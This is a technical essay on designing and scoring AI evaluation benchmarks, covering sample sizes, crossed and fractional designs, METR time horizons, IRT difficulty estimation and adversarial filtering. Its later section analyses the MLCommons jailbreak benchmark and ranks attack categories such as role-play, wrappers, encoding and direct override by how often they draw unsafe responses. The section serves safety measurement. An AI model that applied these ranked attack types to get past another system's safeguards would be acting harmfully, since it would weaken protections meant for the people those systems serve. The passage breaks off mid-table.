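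Much of the disagreement depends on for whom the developer equalizes difficulty. Suppose a reference panel of models averages 70% on representative law items and 45% on representative physics items, and the developer changes the selection until the panel averages 60% on both. The benchmark can still show that one model is unusually good at physics compared with the others, but not that models as a group score lower on physics than on law, because the selection has removed that difference.

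Matching domains on difficulty for people, rather than for models, keeps differences in model performance between domains visible. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. The original tasks came mostly from software and research, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other domains. Horizons were fairly similar for math but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive screens poorly. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on computer use. If METR had chosen computer tasks that models found as hard as the software tasks, the scores would not have shown this difference.

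Human time is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Matching two domains on human time makes sense only if the people timed in each domain have similar expertise in it and similar prior knowledge of the tasks.

If the budget allows, it is best to cover every difficulty band in every domain and to record separately how common each band is in real use. The developer can then use the same model responses to compute one score with the same difficulty mix in every domain, for comparing strengths, and another with each domain's natural mix, for predicting performance. This costs more because the developer has to find items in bands that are rare in a domain, and a few bands may be empty. If no physics question in real use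 is as easy as the easiest law questions, writing some just to fill that band adds little, and it makes more sense to compare strengths only on the bands the domains share.

### How many items a cell needs

If n independent items each have a probability p of drawing an unsafe response, the standard error of the observed rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 24 items, the number of base requests that Maple and colleagues chose for each harm, and a true rate of 20%, this is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 24), or about 8 points. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as wide, or about 16 points either way, although the formula is rough with so few items. Turning it around gives the number of items needed for a margin m:

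n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a rate of 20% to within plus or minus 5 points requires 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 items. Halving the margin to 2.5 points requires four times as many, about 984.

Comparing two categories takes more items than measuring one, because both scores have chance errors. If two domains each have a rate of 20%, a developer needs about 492 items in each to estimate the difference with a margin of error of 5 points. Comparing two models on the same items usually takes fewer, because an unlucky draw of hard items lowers both scores. Kwa and colleagues found that different models' success on the same tasks had an average correlation of about 0.73. With a correlation of that size and similar variances, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about half what it would be if each model had its own random sample of tasks.

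Even in a large benchmark, a cell with few items can influence the overall result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so solving one or two more could raise a model's time horizon considerably. Each of those tasks accounts for about 7 percentage points of the success rate in that range.

Measuring very high reliability also requires many tasks in each cell. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks if they are independent (0.99³⁰⁰), so a smaller set could easily show no failures. If faulty scoring makes 2% of the tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect model can score only 98%.

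A blueprint controls the proportions of items, but a narrow lead between models can still depend on which items were drawn, because each cell holds only a sample of those that could have filled it. Zheng and Yang drew random halves of five benchmarks, always taking the same number of items from each combination of subject group and difficulty band. Among pairs of models within one point of each other on the full benchmark, these halves typically reversed the order of 11% to 35%, depending on the benchmark.

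### Filling only some of the cells

Ten domains, five difficulty bands and ten attack types make 500 cells. At 246 items per cell, a benchmark would need 123,000 items. Few developers could build that many or need a precise score for every cell. In a crossed design, each item counts toward a domain, a difficulty band and an attack type at once. Spread evenly, 2,460 items give 246 for each domain, 246 for each attack type and 492 for each difficulty band. The category averages are as precise as they would be in three separate benchmarks of 2,460 items each, but each cell has only about five items, so its score is almost useless by itself.

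Five items in each of 500 cells may still be hard to collect. A fractional design fills only some of the cells, chosen so that the categories stay balanced. The best-known pattern is the Latin square, in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. Here is one with three domains, three attacks and three difficulty bands. It fills 9 of the 27 possible cells.

| Domain | Role-play | Encoding | Multi-turn |
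|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| Privacy | Medium | Hard | Easy |
| Violence | Hard | Easy | Medium |

Every domain has one easy, one medium and one hard cell, and so does every attack. If the effects of domain, attack and difficulty are additive, the averages are comparable across domains, attacks and difficulty levels.

That assumption can't be checked with this design. Suppose encoding works especially well on privacy requests, adding 30 points to the rate of unsafe responses only for that pair. The pair's only cell contains hard items, so the average for hard items rises by 10 points and difficulty appears to matter more than it does. With all 27 cells filled, the pair would occur once in each difficulty band and raise all three averages by the same 3.3 points, so the differences between bands would stay the same. As in a nested design, two explanations can't be told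 apart, but here the problem comes only from interactions, and simple additive effects can still be separated.

The larger benchmark can use a similar pattern. The developer numbers the domains and the attacks from 0 to 9, adds the two numbers for each pair, and uses the remainder after division by 5 to assign the difficulty band. This fills 100 of the 500 cells, with about 25 of the 2,460 items in each, and every domain and every attack appears twice in each band. If the developer moves every pair to the next band at each release, five releases cover all 500 cells. Models being compared then have to be tested on the same release, because each release has different combinations of domain, attack and difficulty.

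Developers can also use rotation to assign attacks to base requests. Applying all ten attacks to every request allows a clean comparison of attacks, but 246 items in a domain then come from about 25 requests. Items that share a request tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between them and m is the number of items per request, n items carry roughly as much information about the domain's average as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items. With ten attacks and a correlation of 0.5, 246 items are worth about 45. Giving each request a single attack uses 246 different requests and makes the domain average more precise, but attacks are harder to compare because each is tested on different requests. Developers should repeat requests if they care most about comparing attacks and rotate attacks if they care most about domain averages. If they expect certain attacks to work better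 for certain harms, they should also include items at more than one difficulty level for each combination of domain and attack.

### Nested task sets in METR's time horizons

METR's suite is a prominent case in which a facet that looks continuous is partly nested. The original version had 170 tasks, most of them from three sets. SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, HCAST supplied 97 software tasks of between 1 minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied 7 machine-learning research tasks, all rated at 8 hours. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

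P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the two-parameter IRT model, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty and has a slope for each model instead of each item.

The shortest tasks come only from SWAA, and every SWAA task is shorter than the shortest HCAST task. One three-second SWAA task is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, while a typical HCAST task takes several steps. Length, format and source therefore all change at about the one-minute mark. Success rates also jump there, and the results can't show how much of the jump is due to length alone.

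Kwa and colleagues checked whether this undermines the trend by leaving out SWAA. They found that horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than over the whole period since 2019, which they consider reasonable agreement. METR concedes that the error bars are very wide without the short tasks, but argues that whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds hardly matters for the slope. This is a fair defense of the long-run trend, which spans several powers of ten, but it does not help explain why a particular model fails on longer tasks.

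For recent models, the suite's longest tasks matter more. Seven of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite came from RE-Bench, so a model's result on long tasks depended heavily on one kind of machine-learning work. In January 2026, METR (2026) announced a new version with 228 tasks, having added 73, all from HCAST, and removed 15. The new version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If all seven RE-Bench tasks remained, they made up less than a quarter of those.

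The new mix also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, as the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The two estimates use somewhat different sets of models, and the new figure lies within the old one's confidence interval. Still, METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. It says the update highlighted how important it is to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure, which is the third step of a blueprint.

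The people who supply the human times may also be nested within difficulty, with stronger people doing the harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, but it could not test whether METR assigned tasks this way. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the doubling time could change. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

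Even with accurate times, spreading tasks evenly by length would not spread them evenly by difficulty for models. In the preprint *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyses the 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that difficulty for models hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The change from SWAA to HCAST can't directly explain the flat stretch, because all SWAA tasks are shorter than the tasks in that range.

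METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks results for new models, lists the same three sources. Since May 2026 it has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated evaluations include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

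Adding such tasks makes the evaluations more like real research, but could create a new form of nesting. If the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, a low success rate on them could come from their length or their open-endedness. To separate these effects, a developer needs open-ended tasks that take an hour or two and automatically checkable ones that take weeks.

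## Measuring the difficulty of items

A developer can use a blueprint to spread difficulty evenly across domains only if they know how difficult each item is. There are five main ways to measure this. Two of them, failure rates and IRT estimates, use answers from a set of models called the reference panel.

| Method | What it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from authors or experts | A few minutes of a qualified person's time per item | Items that are hard for people may be easy for models |
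| Human solving time | Skilled people working through every item | Times depend on who does the work |
| Failure rate over a panel | One answer per item from each model | Rates depend on how strong the panel is |
| IRT estimate | Preferably many answers per item, from models of very different ability | Estimates are unstable with few models |
| Prediction from the text | Almost nothing per item, once a predictor exists | Wording is a weak guide to what models get wrong |

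### Labels

The cheapest way to measure an item's difficulty is to ask people to rate it. Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) did this in *AraLingBench*, an Arabic test with 30 multiple-choice questions in each of five categories, such as spelling and syntax. Linguists wrote the questions, and native speakers without linguistic training screened out those they found too easy. Three annotators then rated each remaining question as easy, medium or hard, and the majority rating became its label. This produced 50 easy, 74 medium and 26 hard questions.

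Across 35 models, median accuracy was 58% on the easy questions, 50% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 73.1% on hard questions and 50.0% on medium ones. Luck may explain a good part of this 23-point gap, because its standard error is about 10 points and the model was picked from 35 as an example. All the models answered the same 26 hard questions, so the 4-point difference between the hard and medium medians amounts to about one question. These results don't establish that the hard questions were easier than the medium ones, but models clearly did not find the questions labelled hard much harder than the rest.

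The labels also meant different things in different categories. In syntax, accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard, while in morphology (the forms of words) models sometimes did better on hard questions than on medium ones. Giving both categories the same share of "hard" questions would therefore not make them equally difficult. Zbib and colleagues suspect that some of the hard questions use constructions common in training text. They recommend combining human labels with a pilot test on representative models.

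Labels based on a theory of learning can also fail to match how hard items are for models. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* has exactly 25% of its items at each of four levels, from remembering to analyzing. In teaching, the three lower levels were significantly harder for the models than analysis, but in diet, remembering and applying were significantly easier than analysis. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 70% on remembering and 90% on analysis in teaching, but 65% and 59% in diet. Equal shares of each level therefore don't give the two domains the same mix of difficulty.

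One possible reason is that the levels differ mainly in how the answer options are worded. At the analysis level, each option comes with an advantage and a disadvantage, and this extra text may help a model match the right option to the scenario. It's not clear why the extra text would help in teaching but not in diet.

Developers can also derive difficulty labels from model scores, but they then have to compare different kinds of score. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, built a benchmark of 24,663 items in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. They sorted the items into five levels of difficulty by how well 14 models performed, using a different measure for each type of task. The last column of the table shows the label an item would get if the models scored 57% of the maximum on it, which for a multiple-choice question means that 8 of the 14 models answered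 correctly.

| Task type | Measure | "Very hard" | Label at 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and similar | Number of models correct, out of 14 | 0 to 2 | Medium |
| Reading comprehension | Overlap with a reference answer, 0 to 1 | Up to 0.05 | Very easy |
| Translation | Overlap with a reference translation, 0 to 1 | Up to 0.10 | Easy |
| Open questions | Score from an AI judge, 0 to 5 | Up to 1.0 | Medium |

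Using different cutoffs is reasonable, because a good translation can share few words with the reference. But Li and colleagues took the cutoffs for reading and translation partly from the documentation of commercial products and spaced the others evenly. This procedure doesn't ensure that a "very hard" translation is as hard as a "very hard" multiple-choice question. If one category is mostly translation and another is mostly multiple choice, equal shares of each label don't show that the categories are equally difficult.

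### Human time and prediction from the text

Human solving time has a natural unit and doesn't depend on any model, but it is expensive to measure. If three skilled people each spend 30 minutes on each of 500 items, the developer must pay for 750 hours of work. Even then, the times vary with expertise, as METR's comparison of contractors and staff showed. Time is also a poor measure of difficulty for questions of pure recall, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, because people who know the answer give it within seconds and thinking longer doesn't help the others.

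Predicting difficulty from an item's text is attractive because it can be done before any model has answered the item. A developer can train a predictor on items of known difficulty or ask a language model for a rating. Sun and colleagues report that, in a comparison made for Easy2Hard-Bench, a set of items with difficulty estimates, people's judgments of which of two items was harder agreed better with IRT estimates than with GPT-4's ratings.

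In their BenchFill method, Sun and colleagues prompt a language model to rewrite existing items to a target difficulty, giving it nearby items with known difficulties as examples. They then test every rewritten item on a panel of models to measure its actual difficulty, rather than relying on the text alone.

### Failure rates

The simplest model-based measure of difficulty is the share of models in a panel that fail an item. It takes one run of the benchmark per model, and the answers often already exist. But an item's failure rate depends on the strength of the panel, and so does the gap in failure rate between items. The table shows the success rates that the one-parameter IRT formula gives for a weak panel, where every model has an ability of 0, and a strong panel, where every model has an ability of 3.

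| Item difficulty | Weak panel | Strong panel |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 27% | 88% |
| 3 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% |

A developer who matched categories using the weak panel might treat law items of difficulty 3 and physics items of difficulty 5 as equally hard, because their success rates differ by only 4 percentage points. Stronger models would score 50% in law and 12% in physics. This can easily happen as a benchmark ages, because new models are often much stronger than the developer's panel.

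Guessing adds noise to difficulty labels. If none of the 14 models in a panel can work out the answer to a four-option question and each guesses independently, an average of 3.5 will be right. Under the scheme Li and colleagues used, only about 28% of such questions would be labeled "very hard", about 61% "hard" and about 11% "medium" or easier.

Sun and colleagues object to raw failure rates because the rates don't account for how capable the failing models are. This matters most when different models have answered different items. If models of ability 0 answer one item and models of ability 2 answer another, and each group gets half its answers right, the failure rates are equal but the difficulties are 0 and 2. When every model has answered every item equally often, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. The spacing between items still changes,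 which affects comparisons of averages across categories.

### Estimating difficulty with IRT

The first step is to choose a panel of models with a wide range of ability. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues took models from a public leaderboard, ordered them by overall capability and divided the list into roughly equal intervals. They chose one model from each interval and added a few from the top and bottom, for a total of 12 models ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Weak models can't solve many agent tasks, so for agent benchmarks they used published results from between 15 and 66 strong models.

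Each of the 12 models then answered each item up to 32 times, which gives a success rate for every pair of model and item instead of a single right or wrong answer. That is up to 384 answers per item, or 384,000 for a benchmark of 1,000 items. Before fitting anything, Sun and colleagues ran four checks on whether the results were informative and consistent enough. For example, if every model always gets an item right, the results show that the item is easy for this panel but not how easy.

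Fitting means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the table. The easiest case to follow is a single item when the abilities are already known. For example, three models with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 each answer an item 32 times and get 6, 12 and 20 answers right, a total of 38. The one-parameter formula gives the expected total for any difficulty.

| Difficulty tried | Expected right answers out of 96 |
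|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 |
| 0.5 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 28.4 |

The best-fitting difficulty, about 0.49 here, is the one at which the expected total equals the observed total. Its standard error is about 0.2 logits. If each model had answered only once, the standard error would be about 1.3 logits, too large for the estimate to be useful.

In practice the abilities are unknown too. One solution is to hold the difficulties fixed while updating the abilities, then do the reverse, and repeat until neither changes much. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which introduces the logical-proof benchmark ProofGrid, uses a method of this kind. Sun and colleagues instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of abilities and difficulties and draws the better-fitting ones more often. The spread of these draws shows how uncertain each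 estimate is.

The developer also has to choose a formula for estimating difficulty. For multiple-choice items, Sun and colleagues add a guessing parameter. Letting discrimination vary between items adds another parameter for each item and changes what ability means. As *Position* (2025) points out, two models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates because they miss items with different discrimination.

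Finally, the developer checks the fit. Sun and colleagues used three standard diagnostics. The first checks whether separate runs of the sampler reach the same answer. The second estimates how many independent draws the sample is equivalent to, since successive draws resemble each other. The third counts the steps at which the numerical calculation failed. These diagnostics can show that the computation worked, but not that the formula describes the models well. Sun and colleagues therefore also refitted with one model left out at a time and compared the results with those from more complex formulas. They concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates on the benchmarks they tested this way.

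Once the panel's abilities are known, adding a new item takes less work, because the panel answers it and the developer estimates only its difficulty, as in the example with three models. BenchFill uses this method for its rewritten items. On a scale from 0 to 1, the items it selected missed their target difficulty by an average of 0.005. That figure probably understates the typical miss, because BenchFill can generate up to 128 candidates for each target and keeps the one whose estimate is closest. Some of those estimates are close by luck, and fresh answers from the same panel would probably show larger misses.

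### How many models are enough

Estimates of how many test-takers IRT needs vary widely. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* calls a full IRT analysis infeasible with its eight models, because IRT typically needs more than 300 test-takers whose answers are independent. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), by contrast, reports a simulation in which success rates from two test-takers were enough to recover the parameters of the one-parameter model almost perfectly. With single right or wrong answers instead of success rates, comparable accuracy required at least 64 test-takers.

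The result for two test-takers depends on generous assumptions. The simulated success rates had an error of 0.01. For a model that answers an item correctly half the time, a developer would need about 2,500 answers to get an error that small, and 32 answers give an error of about 0.09. The simulated test-takers also followed the formula exactly, while real models deviate from it. For example, a model may have seen a close variant of one item in training and may misread the format of another.

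Having each model answer an item repeatedly reduces the error from chance, but not the error that arises because individual models depart from the formula on particular items. If a typical departure is 1 logit and the departures are independent, a panel of 12 models leaves an error of about 0.3 logits in the item's difficulty, however often each model answers. A panel of 300 would reduce that error to about 0.06 logits.

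Errors of 0.3 logits will put many items in the wrong difficulty band. They mostly average out over a category of 100 items if they are unrelated, but they may well be related. If several models in the panel happen to be unusually good at law, every law item will seem easier than it is for other models, and adding more law items won't reduce this error.

In the preprint *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the methods more systematically. Benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and many more items than human exams, and the abilities of language models may be skewed or form clusters. The researchers took item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, simulated tables of answers under 18,000 conditions, and compared four kinds of estimation software, including a neural network of the type that *Lost in Benchmarks?*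 proposes. Classical methods sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks. Those that could sometimes gave unreliable results for items and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

The choice of software can affect the difficulty estimates. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), the program py-irt produced substantially worse estimates than the alternatives. The program mirt returned no result with 2,000 or 5,000 items, which the researchers attribute to items that nearly all models answer alike or pairs of items with almost identical answers. Both kinds of items are common in real benchmarks. Researchers still use py-irt, including for safety tests in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026).

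Items that every model fails are especially hard to measure because a higher difficulty always fits the data better. Without further constraints, the estimate grows without limit. Researchers prevent this with a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before seeing the data. ProofGrid, which estimates two parameters per item from the answers of 24 models, relies on priors for this reason, though its developers acknowledge that priors don't remove the basic shortage of data. If 24 models of ability 0 each fail an item once, a normal prior centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a difficulty of about 2.3. Raising the standard deviation to 3 gives about 4.0. The data are the same in both cases, so the estimated difficulty of such an item depends largely on the prior.

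Some studies use much larger panels of models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a preprint, uses 1,000 models on all 14,042 items of MMLU. Difficulty estimates made separately from two random halves of the 1,000 models had a correlation of 0.992.

This is strong evidence that the estimates are precise, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on the panel. The 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones and only 50 combinations of model family and size. Most of these combinations probably occur in both halves, so quirks that the families share would appear in both sets of estimates and raise the correlation. A stricter test would put entire families, or older and newer models, in different halves.

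### Grading items by the models under comparison

Many developers estimate difficulty from the same models whose scores they then report. Li and colleagues, for instance, sorted their items by the performance of 14 models and then compared the same models at each level. Performance declined steadily from "very easy" to "very hard", and they concluded that the levels capture how complex the tasks are. But their sorting method almost guaranteed a decline, because a multiple-choice item was "very hard" only if at most 2 of the 14 models answered it correctly. The models' average accuracy on those items therefore couldn't exceed about 14%. Two of the tested models also judged answers to the open questions, so they helped set the difficulty of items on which they were then compared.

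The same thing happens even when items don't differ in difficulty. If three models answer every item by tossing a coin, and a developer calls an item hard when at most one of them is right, the models will average 25% on the hard items and 75% on the easy ones. A larger panel shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. With 14 coin-tossing models, average accuracy is about 37% on items that most models failed and 63% on items that most got right. Real items do differ in difficulty, so only part of an observed decline is spurious, but a developer can't tell from the scores alone how large that part is.

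Measuring difficulty by how many models in a panel fail an item distorts the results of the models in that panel. When a model fails an item, its failure makes the item more likely to count as hard. The model's score on hard items is therefore too low and its score on easy items too high. The distortion is largest when the panel is small or the model has unusual strengths and weaknesses.

Developers can avoid this problem by rating each item's difficulty for a given model using only the other models' answers. In the coin-tossing example, a model then scores 50% on both hard and easy items, as it should. For IRT estimates, the developer refits without that model's answers. It's safer to leave out closely related models too, because two versions of one model often fail the same items for the same reasons.

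Leaving each model out in turn can make an item near a boundary count as hard for one model and medium for another, so the models are no longer compared on exactly the same hard items. A separate reference panel, like the healthy subjects in the Chapmans' matching, avoids this because no model in the comparison influences the difficulty of any item. The panel still has to cover the right range of ability, which is difficult when the models under comparison are the strongest available.

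### Items kept because a model failed them

Some developers use a model's failures to decide which items to include, perhaps because existing tests have become too easy or because they don't want to pay for items that every model will pass. This makes a benchmark harder, but by different amounts for different models.

Suppose models A and B each answer 65 of 100 candidate items correctly. Both succeed on 50, both fail on 20, and each succeeds on 15 that the other fails. If a developer keeps only the 35 items that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 15 out of 35, or 43%, although they were equally good on the full set. A model closely related to A would also do badly, because it would share many of A's failures.

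If some of A's failures were bad luck, A will score above zero when it answers the kept items again. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It reduces the bias against A, but it also means the items are easier for A than they appeared in screening.

The main experimental evidence is from an earlier generation of models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy items from a dataset. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the text; this model is called the adversary. It removes each item that enough of the classifiers answer correctly, then repeats the process on the remaining items. The researchers filtered four datasets with each of 18 models as the adversary,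 then tested all 18 on every filtered version.

The filtering made the tests harder. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, while random guessing would score about 33%. The models' scores were so close together that a few items could change their order, and the rankings varied considerably with the choice of adversary.

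Filtering most disadvantaged the model used as the adversary. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on items filtered with the same pretrained model, it almost always fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. The tested model and the adversary were separately trained copies, so the bias applied to models with a common origin, not just to the copy that did the filtering.

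Signs of the same bias also appeared when people wrote the items. For ANLI, a later dataset of the same kind as MNLI, writers tried to produce examples that a given model would get wrong. In the second and third rounds that model was RoBERTa-Large, and it scored markedly below chance on the items from those rounds, while most other models scored about at chance. This evidence is thinner because only two of the models that people had written against were among the 18.

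Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the adversary used for filtering, the less human labelers agreed on the items that remained. They measured this on two of the datasets, where five people had labeled each item. Some of the remaining items may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled, and a model that answers a mislabeled item correctly is marked wrong. Any difficulty measure based on model failures has this weakness, so developers should check the hardest items by hand before using them to fill the hard cells of a blueprint.

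These measurements are now mainly of historical interest. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each one separately for each task, whereas developers now usually test general models by prompting them. The size of the bias could be quite different today. But the example with models A and B still applies as long as different models fail different items, however the models work.

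Screening against several models instead of one spreads the disadvantage among them, as Maple and colleagues did in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. Each base request they kept had drawn unsafe responses from at least 2 of the 12 screening models, or about 17%. The eight models they tested later had a baseline rate of only 11%. Regression to the mean could explain some of the drop, and the eight models may also have been safer than the 12 used for screening. In a comparison, any of those 12 or closely related models are likely to look somewhat less safe than unrelated models that are equally safe overall.

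Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, though they note that this costs more and still leaves too many items on which people disagree. They also recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure the filtered dataset's difficulty. A developer who has already filtered against one model can at least name it and report its scores, and those of related models, separately from the ranking.

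## Building and scoring categories of attack

The difficulty of an item in a jailbreak benchmark depends on both the base request and the attack applied to it. The methods in the previous section measure the difficulty of the finished item, not how much the request and the attack each contribute. A developer who wants to report which categories of attack are strongest therefore has to plan which attacks to apply to which requests.

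### Trying every attack on the same requests

Suppose two attacks are equally strong, each turning a quarter of the responses that would have been safe into unsafe ones. A developer tries the first on requests that get unsafe responses 4% of the time without an attack, and the second on requests where this baseline rate is 40%. The first attack scores 4 + 0.25 × 96, or 28%, and the second scores 40 + 0.25 × 60, or 55%. The second looks almost twice as strong only because the model was already more likely to answer its requests.

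Subtracting each baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the first attack then adds 24 points and the second adds 15, so the first looks stronger.

Researchers sometimes test attacks on different requests. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a preprint, reports on seven attacks, each tested on a list of 50, 100 or 200 requests from the same pool. Two of the attacks had 100 requests each, but according to one automated judge the baseline rate was 11% on one list and 5% on the other. The preprint advises readers to compare each attack with its own baseline rather than with the other attacks. That is sound advice for deciding whether an attack works, but it leaves no good way to rank the attacks.

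Crossing attacks with requests means trying every attack on the same requests, so all attacks share one baseline. Any difference in their success rates must then come from the attacks themselves, the number of attempts, the judge, or chance. Crossing also requires each attack to belong to only one category, since an attack counted under both role-play and encoding would affect both scores. Maple and colleagues classify attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and assign each attack to its dominant mechanism.

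Even in a crossed design, an attack may work much better on some requests than on others. In the preprint *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) therefore treat each combination of a request and one or more modifications as an item with its own difficulty. Nine reference models answer each item 40 times, and they fit a one-parameter IRT model to the results. For harmful requests, they start with 875 requests and 397 modifications. With just one modification per item, there are already 347,375 possible items, so they can test only a small sample.

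Wang and colleagues estimate a separate scale for each of their four categories, which include refusing harmful requests and not refusing harmless ones. On each scale, they set the average ability of the nine models to zero. An item of difficulty 1 is therefore hard for those models in its category, but its difficulty can't be compared with that of an item in another category. A developer could instead put several kinds of harm on one scale, but only by assuming that the same ability lets a model resist all of them.

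### The MLCommons design

The MLCommons benchmark that Maple and colleagues describe uses a large crossed design. It combines 264 base requests, 24 for each harm, with twelve attacks, and tests eight systems with public weights. The researchers excluded one attack from the analysis because the automated judge could not assess it properly, so the results cover eleven attacks and one of the eight attack categories has no score.

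The base requests came from about 12,000 practice prompts for AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark. The screening used 12 systems and required at least two unsafe responses to a request, as some evidence that it could draw harmful content. It also favored requests that most systems handled safely, so that an attack had some safe behavior to break. Two reviewers made the final choice, favoring short, direct and clearly written requests that every attack could transform. This makes it practical to cross requests with attacks, but the scores are then for short, direct requests, which may not be typical of what attackers ask.

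The researchers dropped a twelfth category, specialized advice on subjects such as medicine and law. A response in that category needs only a disclaimer to count as safe, and someone who uses a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers.

Each system received every request once as written, which gives the baseline, and again after the attacks had transformed it, with the same generation settings. The main result is the Resilience Gap, a measure that MLCommons introduced in a 2025 white paper on version 0.5 of the benchmark:

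Resilience Gap = safe-response rate at baseline − safe-response rate under attack

A positive gap means the attacks made the system less safe. Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

This average describes few of the systems well. The three smaller ones, with no more than 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the average weights all eight systems equally, the five larger ones must have a mean gap of about −0.5 points. Three of those five had negative gaps, so they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that the systems may have recognized the attacks, that they may have failed to understand the transformed requests, or that the judge may have failed to understand the responses. Only the first explanation would mean that the systems were more resistant.

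Attack categories also differed greatly. The mean share of unsafe responses was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for wrappers and schemas, but between 12.0% and 14.9% for encoding, direct override and two kinds of perturbation. Because the categories share the same requests, readers can compare them all with the same baseline of 11.08%, which the strongest category raised by about 25 percentage points and the weakest by about one.

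Such a ranking may still depend on the systems tested. A system that can't decode an encoded request usually responds harmlessly regardless of its safety training. The low score for encoding could therefore reflect the systems' limited ability, and the same attacks might do better against a more capable system with the same safety training.

The crossing also seems slightly incomplete. With 24 requests, eleven attacks and eight systems, each harm should have 2,112 responses under attack. Some of the published rates, such as 22.66% for intellectual property, don't correspond to a whole number of responses out of 2,112. Some responses must be missing, or the average must weight them unequally. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because MLCommons keeps the assignment of attacks to requests private to make the benchmark harder to game.

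The choice of attacks could have introduced another bias. Most attacks have several settings, and the researchers picked those that succeeded most often on about 15 separate requests and three models. One of those models, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight systems in the benchmark, and one attack used a version of it to generate prompts. Maple and colleagues calculate that removing this attack could lower Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe rate R by at most (1 − R)/10. The drop is largest if the attack always succeeded, which would leave the other ten attacks with a rate of (11R − 1)/10. For an R of 30%, the largest drop is 7 points. This bound does not cover bias from the choice of settings for the other ten attacks.

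### Equal counts with unequal baselines

The table shows that baselines differed between categories even though each had the same number of requests. Every published baseline matches a whole number out of 192 responses (24 requests to eight systems), and the eleven counts add up to 234 of 2,112, which gives the overall 11.08%.

| Harm | Unsafe at baseline, of 192 | Baseline | Under attack | Gap in points |
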